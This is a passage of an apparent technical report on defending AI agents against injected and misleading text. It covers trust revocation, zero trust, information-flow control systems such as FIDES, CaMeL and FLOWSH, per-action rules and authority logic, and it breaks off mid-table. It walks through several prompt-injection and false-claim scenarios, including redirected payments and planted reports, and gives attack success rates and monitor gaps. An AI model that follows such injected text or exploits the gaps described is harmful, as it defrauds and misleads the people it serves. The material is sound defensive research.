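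An agent's memory system may not apply a revocation at all. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems pairs of company policies, each made up of an old policy and its replacement. In one pair, the old policy let a single operator transfer up to $1,000,000 and the new one forbade this. No system enforced the revocation in every case. Some never recorded it, some recorded it but didn't show it to the application, and some showed it but still returned the old policy. Two systems returned both policies and ranked the old one higher in every scenario. Agents that used these two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

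Checking who wrote the policies wouldn't have helped, because the company had written both. Shen and colleagues built a guard that inspects each record when the agent reads it and withholds any it can identify as revoked or in conflict with its replacement. The guard works only if the memory system shows that a record has been revoked, or if the old and new texts clearly disagree.

Rechecking at use means consulting the current source, such as the staff directory, every time the agent acts. Zero trust extends this to continuous evaluation. Rechecking avoids out-of-date copies but adds a lookup to each action, and if the directory is down, the agent must stop or act without the check. A company can limit these problems by rechecking only before serious actions, such as payments, and relying on expiry dates for the rest. It would still need a way to revoke labels in an emergency.

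### Revoking what the agent derived

When a company revokes an author's label, the agent may still have summaries and permissions that it derived from her text. Whether the company should remove these too depends on why it revoked the label. If the colleague who wrote the payment procedure retires, her procedure is still as trustworthy as before. If an attacker took over her account in September, everything posted from it since then is suspect, along with whatever the agent derived from it. The company therefore has to record the reason for each revocation and the date from which it applies.

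*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for permissions that one agent passes to another. Suppose an organisation authorises one agent to export data, that agent authorises a second, and the organisation then revokes the first agent's authority. The second agent's permission ends if it depended entirely on the first agent's, but survives if the organisation had also authorised the second agent directly.

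Before the revocation, these two situations look the same in a list of who may do what, so the system has to record who authorised whom. Choi and colleagues prove that, for N agents and one type of permission, a system that never revokes anything needs about N bits of memory, while one that allows revocation can need about N². For 100 agents, N² is 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte.

A database can easily hold that much, but a short summary may leave out the part that matters. The researchers gave four open models pairs of cases that needed opposite answers. With only a 256-token extract of the events, the models got both answers right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When trusted software also supplied the correct decision, they got both right in 15 or 16 pairs. This second condition tested whether models follow a decision they are given, so the result supports leaving the calculation to software.

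The same rule works for facts. Suppose the accounts agent has noted a supplier's new account number from two sources, a colleague's message and the clerk's record of a phone call to the supplier. If the message turns out to have come from a hijacked account, the phone call still supports the number. But if the clerk had just copied the number from the message, nothing would support it and the note should be deleted.

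To apply the rule, the system has to know what each note depends on. Software can log everything the agent had read when it wrote a note, but *MemShift* (2026) points out that such a log only approximates the real dependencies. An agent may read forty documents and use two, so revoking trust in one author could remove many notes that didn't draw on her work. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a narrower method, in which a second model scores how much each source influenced a note. The note then gets the trust level of the riskiest source that scores above a threshold. This keeps more useful notes, but if the second model scores a harmful source too low, that source won't affect the note's trust level.

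Neither method works once the record of sources is gone. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that deleting a fact also means removing it from logs, summaries and stored skills, and that systems which condense their memories may already have destroyed the records needed to trace it. The company would then have to discard the affected memory or rebuild it from original documents.

Revoking a note also doesn't reverse a payment the agent has already made because of it. A good provenance record can still help because it links each memory to the actions it influenced, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains. The accounts office could use the record to list the payments that relied on the hijacked colleague's messages, and ask the bank to recall those payments.

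## What zero-trust security offers and where it stops

Rechecking an author's standing each time an agent acts is one application of zero trust. Security engineers developed it for company networks, which had a similar problem. Companies decided once that someone was an insider and then trusted whatever that person's computer did.

### From trusted networks to zero trust

Companies traditionally defended their networks at the edge. A firewall blocked outsiders, and anyone inside could reach many systems after logging in once. An attacker who got past the firewall could move from one machine to the next with little resistance.

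In 2010 John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, compared networks that trust internal traffic to a sweet with a hard shell and a chewy centre. He argued that companies should stop trusting that traffic, an approach he called zero trust. That January, Google had disclosed that intruders had broken into its corporate network and stolen intellectual property. The campaign, known as Operation Aurora, also hit other companies. Google responded by building BeyondCorp, which grants access to internal applications based on the employee's identity and the state of her computer, whether she is in the office or a café.

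The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its account of the approach in 2020. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, give seven tenets, which they describe as an ideal, acknowledging that an organisation may not fully implement all of them:

1. All data sources and computing services count as resources to protect.
2. The organisation secures all communication, and a device earns no trust from being on the internal network.
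3. Each grant of access covers one resource for one session, with only the privileges the task needs.
4. The policy on access is dynamic. It considers the user, the software and the device, and may also consider behaviour and circumstances.
5. The organisation monitors the security of all its devices and software.
6. It authenticates and authorises every subject before allowing access, and continues to reassess trust during the session.
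7. It collects as much information as possible about its systems and uses this to improve its security.

### How the policy engine decides

In NIST's design, a policy enforcement point in front of each resource intercepts requests. Within a separate policy decision point, the policy engine approves or refuses each request, and the policy administrator opens or closes the connection accordingly.

The engine uses a procedure called the trust algorithm. Its inputs are the request, records about the subject (a combination of a user, an application and a device), the state of the device, the resource's requirements, and reports of current threats.

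Rose and colleagues distinguish trust algorithms in two ways. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition on a list, while a score-based one adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold. In a simple version, with a value s_i for each source of evidence and a weight w_i, the engine grants access if

w_1 s_1 + … + w_n s_n > threshold

With a score, strong evidence of one kind can make up for weak evidence of another.

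The algorithms also differ in whether they use the subject's history. A singular algorithm evaluates each request by itself, which is faster but can miss an attacker who stays within an account's normal role. A contextual algorithm also uses the subject's recent activity. In an example from Rose and colleagues, a personnel officer normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day, and a contextual algorithm might raise an alert if her account suddenly opened more than 100.

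### One payment request

Suppose an intruder has taken over a supplier's mailbox and emailed the accounts office a new bank account number. The agent reads the email and tries to pay a $4,000 invoice to that account:

1. The enforcement point in front of the payment system intercepts the request and refers it to the policy engine.
2. The engine identifies the subject as the clerk, the accounts agent and the clerk's computer. The clerk has logged in with a second factor, and the company has approved the agent.
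3. The computer has up-to-date software and no known infection.
4. The clerk may make payments, and $4,000 is below the $10,000 limit.
5. The agent pays about 30 invoices on a normal morning, and this is the twelfth.
6. The engine approves the request, the administrator opens the connection, and the intruder gets the money.

The request meets every condition, so a criteria-based algorithm allows it. A score-based algorithm might give identity a weight of 0.4, the device 0.3 and past behaviour 0.3, with a threshold of 0.8. If the request scores 1, 1 and 0.9, its total is 0.97 and it passes. A thief using the clerk's login at three in the morning might score only 0.2 for behaviour, for a total of 0.76, and the engine would refuse the request or demand another login. The engine can therefore catch some stolen accounts, but it would allow the fraudulent payment because the email isn't among its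 inputs.

A company could require a recorded phone call to the supplier before it pays into any new bank account. This rule would fit into NIST's design and would stop the payment. But it works by checking the bank account, so checking the clerk more often would not replace it.

### What each principle adds to author labels

Several zero-trust principles still apply to an agent's inputs, and they reduce different failures of author labels.

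| Principle | Application to an agent | Failure it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| No trust from location | Text gains no trust from being stored in an internal system | Laundering through databases, tickets and private repositories |
| A decision for each request | Software looks up the author's current standing every time | Stale labels |
| Least privilege | The agent can reach only what its present task needs | Harm from any text that misleads the agent |
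| Continuous evaluation | Software watches the agent and can stop it partway through a task | Hijacked accounts that cause unusual behaviour |
| Assumed breach | The company expects some trusted authors to be hostile | Unlimited harm from insiders |

GitHub's filter breaks the first principle by giving everything in a private repository the approved level. Salesforce's web form had a similar weakness, since a stranger's text became a company record once the system saved it. If neither system based trust on location, the text would keep its original label until somebody endorsed it.

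Deciding on each request separately helps only if the software uses the right identity. GitHub's lockdown mode looked up who had push access, but the flawed server used the first user's credentials for everyone.

Least privilege probably offers the most protection for the least effort, because nobody has to judge the text or its author. In the GitLost attack, a token limited to the public repository would have protected the private file whether the attacker was a stranger or an employee. Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent with open-ended work, because nobody knows in advance which files or tools the agent will need.

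Continuous evaluation detects harm that looks unusual. It might stop an agent that suddenly exports the whole customer database, but Eve only had to save one ordinary sales report. A company that assumes a breach will happen limits the harm in advance. GitHub, for example, prevents its agents from changing anything on the site while they run.

### Checking identity more often

Rose and colleagues describe zero trust as heavily dependent on precise identity management. They acknowledge that a malicious insider, or an attacker with valid credentials, may still reach whatever the account is allowed to use. The benefit of zero trust is that the attacker can't easily go further.

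Frequent checks help only if each one has some chance of exposing the attacker. If that chance is 5% and the checks are independent, 20 checks expose him 64% of the time. But an employee who lies under her own login passes every identity check. Checks on a hijacked account are far from independent, because an attacker who controls an employee's logged-in computer will usually pass the second check for the same reason he passed the first.

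The policy engine also gives a few administrators great power, because anyone who can edit its rules can let an attacker in. Rose and colleagues recommend logging and auditing every rule change. xAI needed the same kind of control over changes to Grok's system prompt.

### Text that never requests access

Zero trust governs whether a subject may use a resource. The supplier's email isn't a subject and never requests access to the payment system. In the accounts office, the engine decides that the agent may read the clerk's mailbox and that it may make a payment for the clerk. Both decisions are correct under the company's policy, but no component checks whether the email determined where the payment went.

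Rose and colleagues foresaw part of this problem in 2020. They warned that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task that the attacker had no right to perform, which is another example of the confused deputy problem. They were discussing agents that help run the security system itself, and they offered no specific remedy.

One could extend the model by treating each piece of text as a subject and the agent's context as the resource to be accessed. GitHub's gateway works roughly this way, and it is useful when an agent can do without strangers' text. But the gateway can only admit an item or withhold it. If it admits the supplier's email so that the agent can read the amount due, the agent can also read the new account number. Letting the agent use the amount but not the account number would require data-flow enforcement, which tracks what the agent does with each value.

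Zero trust also helps little when authors are anonymous. NIST's tenets cover work within an organisation or with its partners, and Rose and colleagues exclude anonymous public services because an organisation can't impose its policies on their users. Much of the text carrying injected instructions comes from anonymous people through web forms, public issues and web pages.

### Ending a session too late

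The policy administrator can end a session as soon as the engine withdraws its approval. Suppose a message from a colleague's hijacked account gives the accounts agent a false account number at 9:50, the agent sends the payment at 9:55, and the security team locks the colleague's account at 10:00. The lock stops the attacker from sending more messages but doesn't reverse the payment.

The same limit applies to confidential files, since locking out a thief doesn't recover what he has already copied. With an agent, though, the harm can continue after the lockout, because an agent that hasn't yet paid still has the false number in its context or notes.

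A check just before the payment would help if the security team had locked the account by then. The software would need a list of everything the agent had read so that it could confirm each author was still in good standing, but at 9:55 every author would still have passed.

### The trust-authorization mismatch

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, traces many attacks to a "trust-authorization mismatch". Systems typically give an agent fixed permissions at login, but how far the agent can be trusted with them depends on what it has read since. An agent that has just read a malicious web page can still use every tool it could use before.

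The researchers propose comparing trust with risk before each action, using a safety margin ratio:

SMR = (T_B × T_I) / R_P

T_B is trust in the agent's beliefs, calculated as the product of three scores for the origin of the information, the model's confidence and the consistency of its reasoning. T_I is trust in the planned step, based on the tool and what it may return. R_P is the risk of the action, calculated as the highest of three scores for exposing confidential data, being hard to reverse and affecting other systems. The agent acts alone if the ratio is above an upper threshold, refuses if it is below a lower one, and asks the user if it is in between.

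In one example, an advertisement contains hidden text that orders a bank transfer. The text's origin scores 0.1 and the model's reading of it scores 0.9, so T_B is 0.09. With T_I at 0.3 and the risk at 1, the ratio is 0.027, far below the example's threshold of 1.5.

Shi and colleagues chose these numbers themselves and didn't run the scheme on a working agent. If no trust score can exceed 1, even a transfer that the user personally ordered could reach a ratio of at most 1, below the threshold of 1.5. The threshold would then stop every transfer, so the example doesn't show that the ratio can distinguish honest transfers from dishonest ones.

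Their other example has no attacker and makes a better case for considering the action itself. A user asks a phone assistant to get tickets in a flash sale, and the assistant taps the screen every 50 milliseconds. The ticket service takes this for bot activity and freezes the user's account. The instruction came from a fully trusted author, so an author label would have raised no concern. The proposed scheme reduces trust in the plan because the tapping is unnatural, and blocks the action.

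The scheme still relies on author-based trust, because its origin score ranks sources in much the same way: system instructions and authenticated users first, internal documents above the open internet, and unverified third parties last. For example, if a moderately risky action has an R_P of 0.3, the model's confidence and T_I are both 0.9, and the reasoning is fully consistent, an instruction planted in a web page with an origin score of 0.1 gives a ratio of 0.27. The same instruction in a colleague's document, with an origin score of 0.9, gives 2.43, which exceeds both thresholds the researchers use in their examples. The scheme does require more trust for more dangerous actions, which a single rank for each author can't do, but Eve would still benefit from being an employee.

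Shi and colleagues also argue that fixed permissions are bound to fail. They prove that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever attempt a forbidden action. They imagine an agent that deletes a system's files if and only if some arbitrary program eventually stops running. A method that could always predict the deletion could also predict whether any program will stop, which is known to be impossible.

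The proof is about prediction, though, and a permission check doesn't require prediction. If the agent has no permission to delete the files, the operating system can refuse the deletion whenever the agent attempts it. The result is a reason to check actions as they happen. It doesn't show that a fixed limit, such as the $10,000 payment cap, is useless.

### Monitoring agents on a computing cluster

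In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) apply continuous evaluation to an agent's actions. Their system, AEGIS, is for computing clusters, where researchers from many projects share machines and storage. They are concerned with the "hijacked authorized agent", which follows an attacker's instructions but uses a real user's credentials, so it passes every identity check.

AEGIS works as follows:

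1. Before a job starts, someone writes a profile of what the agent may do, or software drafts one from the task. It covers which files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, and how much data it may send. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to that job.
2. On each machine, a monitor in the operating system records when the agent opens files, connects to the network or runs programs.
3. Every second, the monitor sends a signed record to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also looks for agents passing data to each other through shared files.
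4. For a minor violation, AEGIS slows the job down. For more serious ones it cuts off shared storage, suspends the job, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

The researchers tested AEGIS on one large machine with four kinds of attack: a poisoned file in shared storage, instructions left in a shared temporary folder, a compromised tool, and two agents working together to remove data. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of about half a second. Most of the delay came from the monitor reporting once a second, and it rose to five seconds when the monitor reported every ten seconds.

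The agents had sent out a median of 50 to 519 bytes before detection, depending on the attack. That is a tiny fraction of a research dataset but enough to contain a password or an encryption key. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS detects the first harmful step but does not prevent it.

The other results come from recorded attacks in a controlled simulation. AEGIS detected all four attacks, while none of four simpler defences detected more than two. It also raised no false alarms during 42 legitimate actions. Even if those actions were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%, and a busy cluster would have many more than 42 actions a day.

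AEGIS has an advantage over author labels because its protection doesn't depend on who wrote the text that hijacked the agent. A profile that forbids access to another project's files works equally well against a stranger's instructions and a colleague's. But all four attacks broke a rule the researchers had written, so the tests don't show what happens when an attacker stays within the rules. For example, the accounts agent's profile would have to let it read email and make payments, so the profile would also allow the payment to the intruder's account.

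### Official guidance on agents

Government guidance on agents is still at an early stage and focuses on their identity. In May 2026, CISA and cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* (CISA, 2026). NIST opened a series on agent identity in August with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and continued it in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Between the two, it finalised guidelines for protecting access tokens from attackers (NIST, 2026). Stolen tokens played a part in both the Cline release and the Binance theft.

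In a February draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), NIST proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards, including its own zero-trust guidelines, could apply to agents. NIST asks the public how zero-trust principles can apply to an agent's authorisation, how to define least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses.

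Most of the draft concerns the identity of the agent and the person it works for. Knowing which agent made a payment, and for whom, would help the accounts office investigate afterward, but it wouldn't expose the false account number. One proposal from Booth and colleagues does address this gap, by tracking the provenance of prompts and other inputs and using it in decisions about what an agent may do. The policy engine could then factor in that the account number came from an outside email.

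This is a plan for a demonstration and has no test results yet. The first phase will cover agents inside organisations, where the organisation can monitor both the agents and the systems they use. It excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't cover a supplier whose own agent sends the invoices.

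## Checking data flows, actions and claims instead of authors

A policy engine can act on the fact that an account number came from an outside email only if software has tracked the number since the agent read it. Security engineers worked out how to track data this way in ordinary programs in the 1970s, and some recent agents use the same idea. Other systems check each action an agent proposes, or check whether an author is entitled to make a particular claim. All of these systems still depend on identity somewhere, but usually for a narrower purpose than ranking every input by its author.

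### The low-water-mark rule

Kenneth Biba devised the low-water-mark rule for secure military computers. Under this rule programs have integrity levels, as data does, and a program's level falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read. Write I(p) for the program's level and I(x) for the level of an item x. After the program reads x, its new level is

I′(p) = min(I(p), I(x))

The program may change an item y only if I(y) ≤ I(p), meaning that y doesn't rank above the program. A program therefore never ranks above anything it has read. If information passes between items through any chain of programs, the last item can't rank higher than the first, so copying untrusted text can't make it trusted.

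Suppose the accounts agent follows this rule, with level 3 for administrators, 2 for employees and 1 for outsiders. The payment settings are at level 3, the payment records at level 2 and a folder of drafts at level 1.

| Step | What the agent reads | Agent's level afterward | What it may still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The administrator's payment cap (3) | 3 | Settings, payment records, drafts |
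| 2 | The clerk's request and the payment procedure (2) | 2 | Payment records, drafts |
| 3 | A supplier's emailed invoice (1) | 1 | Drafts |
| 4 | The company's supplier register (2) | 1 | Drafts |

At step 3 the agent loses the ability to pay because it has read an invoice, as its job requires. An honest invoice has the same effect as a malicious one. Reading the more trusted register at step 4 doesn't help, because the agent's level never rises. The office could restart the agent, but the new session would lose its ability to pay as soon as it opened an invoice.

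One alternative is to refuse the read, as GitHub's read rule does. Another is to keep the program's level fixed, let it read anything, and rely on it to check what it reads. Most ordinary agents work roughly this way, although language models are bad at judging their own inputs.

### How FIDES avoids the fall

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, an agent that can use untrusted data without its main model reading it. Suppose the clerk asks for payment of the amount in the supplier's latest email:

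1. The agent fetches the email. FIDES stores the text in a variable, and the planning model, which chooses the actions, sees only the variable's name.
2. The planning model asks a second, quarantined model for the amount due. The quarantined model can read the email but has no tools. FIDES stores its answer in another variable, which keeps the untrusted label.
3. The planning model calls the payment tool with the account number from the supplier register and the name of the variable that holds the amount.
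4. FIDES checks the call against a policy. The policy could insist that the account number is trusted, and that the planning model chose to pay without reading untrusted text, but accept an untrusted amount.

The planning model never reads the email, so its level doesn't fall. An intruder in the supplier's mailbox can't get his own account number into the payment, but he could inflate the amount.

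Some plans depend on what the text says. If the clerk wants a calendar entry only when an email proposes a meeting, the planning model needs to be told whether the email does. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, and a policy can let the planning model see that answer because one word can hardly carry an instruction. The planning model can also request a variable's full text, but the agent's level then falls as it would under Biba's rule.

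Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older model. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it. "Checks" means that software blocked any action that broke the policy.

| Tasks | Plain agent, no checks | Plain agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
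| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The plain agent's losses in banking and Slack show the low-water-mark problem in practice. Hiding the untrusted text recovered part of the loss. Travel was an exception because the policy allowed many travel tools even after the agent had read untrusted text. The plain agent therefore lost nothing there, and FIDES only added the work of handling variables.

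With the checks on, no injection broke the policy. With the checks off, 152 injections succeeded against the plain agent and 21 against FIDES, whose planning model sometimes read the hidden text and followed the instructions in it. The result with the checks on depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive in a trusted field. A company has to label its data without knowing where the attacks will be.

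### CaMeL and newer results

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, fixes the plan earlier. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the planning model reads only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools, while a quarantined model extracts values from outside text. Each value has tags recording its sources and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy function checks the tags on the arguments and allows or refuses the call.

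*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with a sandbox. If a sandbox lets an agent send email, an injected instruction can put private data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can refuse that message because of where its contents came from. The paper also notes that Python's flexible features make it hard to prove strong guarantees about how information flows.

Neither an injected instruction nor a legitimate document can add a step to CaMeL's plan, so CaMeL can't carry out a to-do list if it learns what is on the list only after it has written the plan. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences such as FIDES and CaMeL have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. The paper's own agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES by telling the planning model what the labels and policies are, so that it can plan around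 them. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to the command line, where one command can read many files and contact many websites. The system runs each command in a sandbox and records what the command opens. It gives everything the command produces the combined label of everything the command read, and stores that label with each file so that it survives into later sessions. It checks changes to files before applying them and network requests before sending them.

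The researchers used GPT-6.2 Sol and a demanding kind of attack, in which an attacker whose text reached the model could dictate its output. The model's own caution therefore made no difference.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Office tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Simple tracking, no approvals | 0 of 32 | 35.3% | 21.3% |
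| FLOWSH, no approvals | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 61.8% |
| FLOWSH with a perfect approver | 0 of 45 | 88.2% | 67.8% |

Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks for agents that use a command line. FLOWSH also took 17% to 34% longer than the unrestricted agent and used 17% to 55% more tokens. Without approvals, it completed all 18 runs of office tasks that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Better tracking has made Biba's problem much smaller, but an agent working without approvals still fails many tasks that require outside text.

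### Insiders' text in trusted data

These systems enforce labels strictly, but somebody still decides which sources are trusted. Costa and colleagues assume that only untrusted sources contain injected instructions. Kolluri and colleagues say the same assumption applies to CaMeL, and they exclude attacks that come through trusted sources.

Suppose a company labels everything its employees write as trusted, and Eve, who planted the false sales report, adds to it an instruction to pay a new account. FIDES doesn't hide her report in a variable, because the report's label is as high as the agent's. The planning model reads the instruction, and if the model follows it, the policy allows the payment. CaMeL limits Eve more because her report can't add a payment to a finished plan. But if the plan is to copy the region's revenue into Bob's summary, her false figure passes the check because it came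 from an approved source.

The company could label employees' documents as untrusted instead. That would stop Eve's instruction from triggering a payment, but it would also stop a colleague's payment procedure from guiding one. Bob would probably still get the false revenue figure, because Costa and colleagues treat an answer to the user as harmless and don't check it.

Software packages raise the same problem. In their Terminal-Bench tests, Kim and colleagues labelled package repositories as trusted and nearly all other websites as untrusted. If a company had used these settings for npm, the unauthorised Cline release would have been labelled trusted. FLOWSH's policy also lets a command send confidential data anywhere if everything it has read is trusted, on the assumption that the user must have intended it. A malicious package from a trusted repository could use that permission to send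 out private files.

### Permission for each action

A system can also ignore the text and check only the action that results. For example, the accounts office could let its agent pay an invoice only once, only if the invoice matches a purchase order, and only to an account in the supplier register. Progent enforces such rules, which extend least privilege from the choice of tool to the details of each call. The rule about accounts would stop the payment to the intruder whether his account number reached the agent in an email, in Eve's report or in a paragraph the clerk pasted.

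Rules like these don't define what a secure agent should achieve overall. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes four conditions that together would make an agent's actions match its user's intent.

| Condition | What it requires | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action traces back to an authenticated user's instruction | The agent obeys an order in an email it was summarising |
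| Data flow integrity | Data in a tool call goes only where its origin allows | A report to a teammate includes passwords from a settings file |
| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant text doesn't change the agent's conclusions | A paper's praise of itself wins it a better review |
| Tool integrity | Each tool does only what its description states | An image generator also copies the user's private keys |

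The researchers rated 11 defences and found that none satisfies all four conditions. They rated CaMeL as fully enforcing the first two, but it does nothing to enforce the other two. CaMeL assumes that tools are honest, and it cannot stop a flattering paper from biasing a review if the paper causes no forbidden tool call. Progent's guarantees cover only the data flows that someone has written a rule for.

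Judgment integrity is the hardest of these to enforce. Let J(q, d) be the agent's conclusion from a request q and data d, and let δ be an addition to the data that doesn't change the right answer. The condition is

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where ⊕ means adding δ to the data. Eve's false figures are an addition of this kind, because the region's actual sales don't depend on what she writes. But software would have to know the actual sales to recognise that, so the formula describes a goal without providing a way to reach it.

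All four conditions can also hold while an insider steals money. Their standard is the authenticated user's intent, so if a dishonest clerk tells the agent to pay her brother's company, the agent meets that standard by paying. Qu and colleagues also allow a user to delegate trust. If the user tells the agent to follow a recipe, for example, the recipe's instructions count as the user's own within that task. An employee who edits the payment procedure would therefore gain the clerk's authority whenever the clerk told the agent to follow it.

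### Confirmation by a person

For serious actions, the software can stop and ask a person for a fresh, single-use approval, as Louck's memory monitor does. Asking for approval is already common. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent worked. None let users attach trust labels to data, although GitHub's approval labels now come close.

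Confirmation adds nothing if the person confirming is the insider, because the dishonest clerk will approve the payment she ordered. An attacker who controls an honest clerk's computer can often approve a payment for her, unless the request goes to a separate device. The office can require a second person to check any new account independently before approving the first payment to it.

Honest people also approve by habit. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Most of those requests are probably legitimate, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but the declining attention is a bad sign. Many products offer an "always allow" button to reduce interruptions. Wang and colleagues warn that each use of it gives the agent more permissions, which are never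 removed later.

Tracking data flows can remove unnecessary approval requests. In the office tasks, the unrestricted agent needed 6.7 approvals per completed task to be safe, and FLOWSH needed 1.2. If an employee can carefully examine 100 requests in a week and her agent completes 100 tasks in that time, she could examine about 15% of the unrestricted agent's requests or 83% of FLOWSH's. But Kim and colleagues didn't test real people. Their simulated approver refused every action that the attack had influenced, so no attack succeeded even against the unrestricted agent. We don't yet know whether FLOWSH's more informative requests lead people to make better decisions.

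PRUDENTIA reduces the number of approvals in another way, by asking the user to endorse a text before the agent reads it. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But the endorsement covers the whole email, so if an eleventh job is hidden in a long paragraph and the user misses it, the agent will treat that job as trusted too.

### "Says" and "controls"

Data tracking and action rules don't stop Eve from misleading Bob, because her report needs no forbidden data flow or tool call. The report should be trusted less because Eve has no standing to report the region's sales.

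Security researchers had a way to write this down long before language models. In the logic of Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, the basic statement is "A says s", where A is a principal and s is a claim or a request. This records only that A said it. To get from there to s itself, a system needs another relation, which resembles jurisdiction in the earlier logic of Burrows, Abadi and Needham:

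A controls s means (A says s) → s

The arrow means that if A says s, the system may accept s. Suppose the company decides that Alice, the regional manager, controls statements about her region's revenue. The system may then accept her report that revenue was $50.5 million, but if Eve reports $10.5 million, it may conclude only that Eve says so.

The logic also handles delegation. If A speaks for B, the system treats anything A says as if B had said it. Lampson and colleagues built their authentication theory on this relation, which can link a person to a deputy or to a communication channel. If Alice lets her assistant speak for her while she is on holiday, his figures count as hers.

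"Controls" is better than an integrity level here because it applies to one statement at a time. For example, Alice can control statements about her region's revenue without controlling those about the company's bank details.

The logic assumes that each statement is already labeled with its speaker. But an agent reads prose, and can easily turn "Eve says revenue fell" into "revenue fell".

### A false claim about a rival

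Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested what happens when an agent makes this mistake. They asked agents to choose one of two software packages from a catalogue. In one example, connreef had been updated 14 months more recently than its rival, poolwarden, and had 69 times as many weekly downloads. But poolwarden's publisher falsely claimed in the package's description that poolwarden was the maintained successor to connreef and that development of connreef had stopped. The agent installed poolwarden.

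The publisher used its real name and wrote only in its own catalogue entry. It didn't hack an account, hide any text or give the agent an instruction. An author label would have been correct but wouldn't have helped.

The researchers built 72 such cases from four package catalogues. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the false claim succeeded in all 72. They then tried several ways to make the author clearer to the agent:

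- They rewrote each description as a quotation from its named publisher. The claim still succeeded in all 72 cases. The model repeated who had said it and then reasoned as if it were established.
- They attached a valid digital signature. The claim succeeded in 69 cases, and in 36 replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe it.
- They named the speakers and added a warning that nobody had checked claims about other packages. The claim succeeded in 51 cases.
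- They put a notice around the false sentence that named its author and told the model not to base its choice on it. The claim succeeded in three cases.

In those three cases, the model mistook the notice for a warning from the catalogue about the honest package. The notice was meant to reduce trust in the claim, but it led the model to treat the claim as if it came from the catalogue.

Susceptibility varies a lot between models. Across 13 others, the false claim succeeded in 50.7% of 840 decisions. It succeeded in none of GPT-5.5's 24 cases, 10 of Claude Opus 5's 24, and 63 of Mistral Nemo's 72. A company could choose a resistant model, but the researchers found that resistance didn't improve steadily with a model's size or age, so the company would have to test each new model.

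Louck and colleagues also ran CaMeL on the same attack. The user asks only for "one dependency", so the package's name has to come from the catalogue. CaMeL refused every task under a policy that rejects names from the catalogue. When the policy accepted a name from the package's own publisher, CaMeL stopped no attacks, because the attacker is the publisher of its own package. Louck and colleagues wrote both policies, since CaMeL comes with none for package catalogues. A cleverer policy might do better, but it would need information about what each sentence claims, which CaMeL's tags don't record.

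### The standing check

The researchers' solution is to check whether the publisher may make the claim, without asking whether it is true. A claim has four parts: the speaker s, the subject u, the kind of statement p and the value v. AUTHORITY(p) is the set of parties whom the catalogue's operator entitles to make statements of kind p about anyone. Then

admissible(s, u, p, v) is true if s = u or s ∈ AUTHORITY(p), and false otherwise

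In poolwarden's false sentence, the speaker is poolwarden, the subject is connreef, the kind of statement is maintenance status and the value is "stopped". Poolwarden isn't connreef, and the operator hasn't authorised it to report on other packages' maintenance, so the claim is inadmissible whatever its value.

The check works in four steps:

1. Software takes an entry's description and adds the publisher's identity from the catalogue's records.
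2. A language model, separate from the agent, finds any claims about other packages in the list.
3. The rule decides whether the publisher has standing to make each claim.
4. If a claim fails, software removes the sentence that makes it and the agent chooses again. Otherwise the description stays as it was.

Only the second step relies on a model to interpret prose. The inadmissible sentence is removed before the agent chooses, so the agent never has to decide how much weight to give a label.

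The table compares this with two other defences, using the 131 of 144 attacks across two models that succeeded without a defence. The honest choices come from real npm packages with no planted claims.

| Defence | Attacks stopped, of 131 | Honest choices changed, of 348 |
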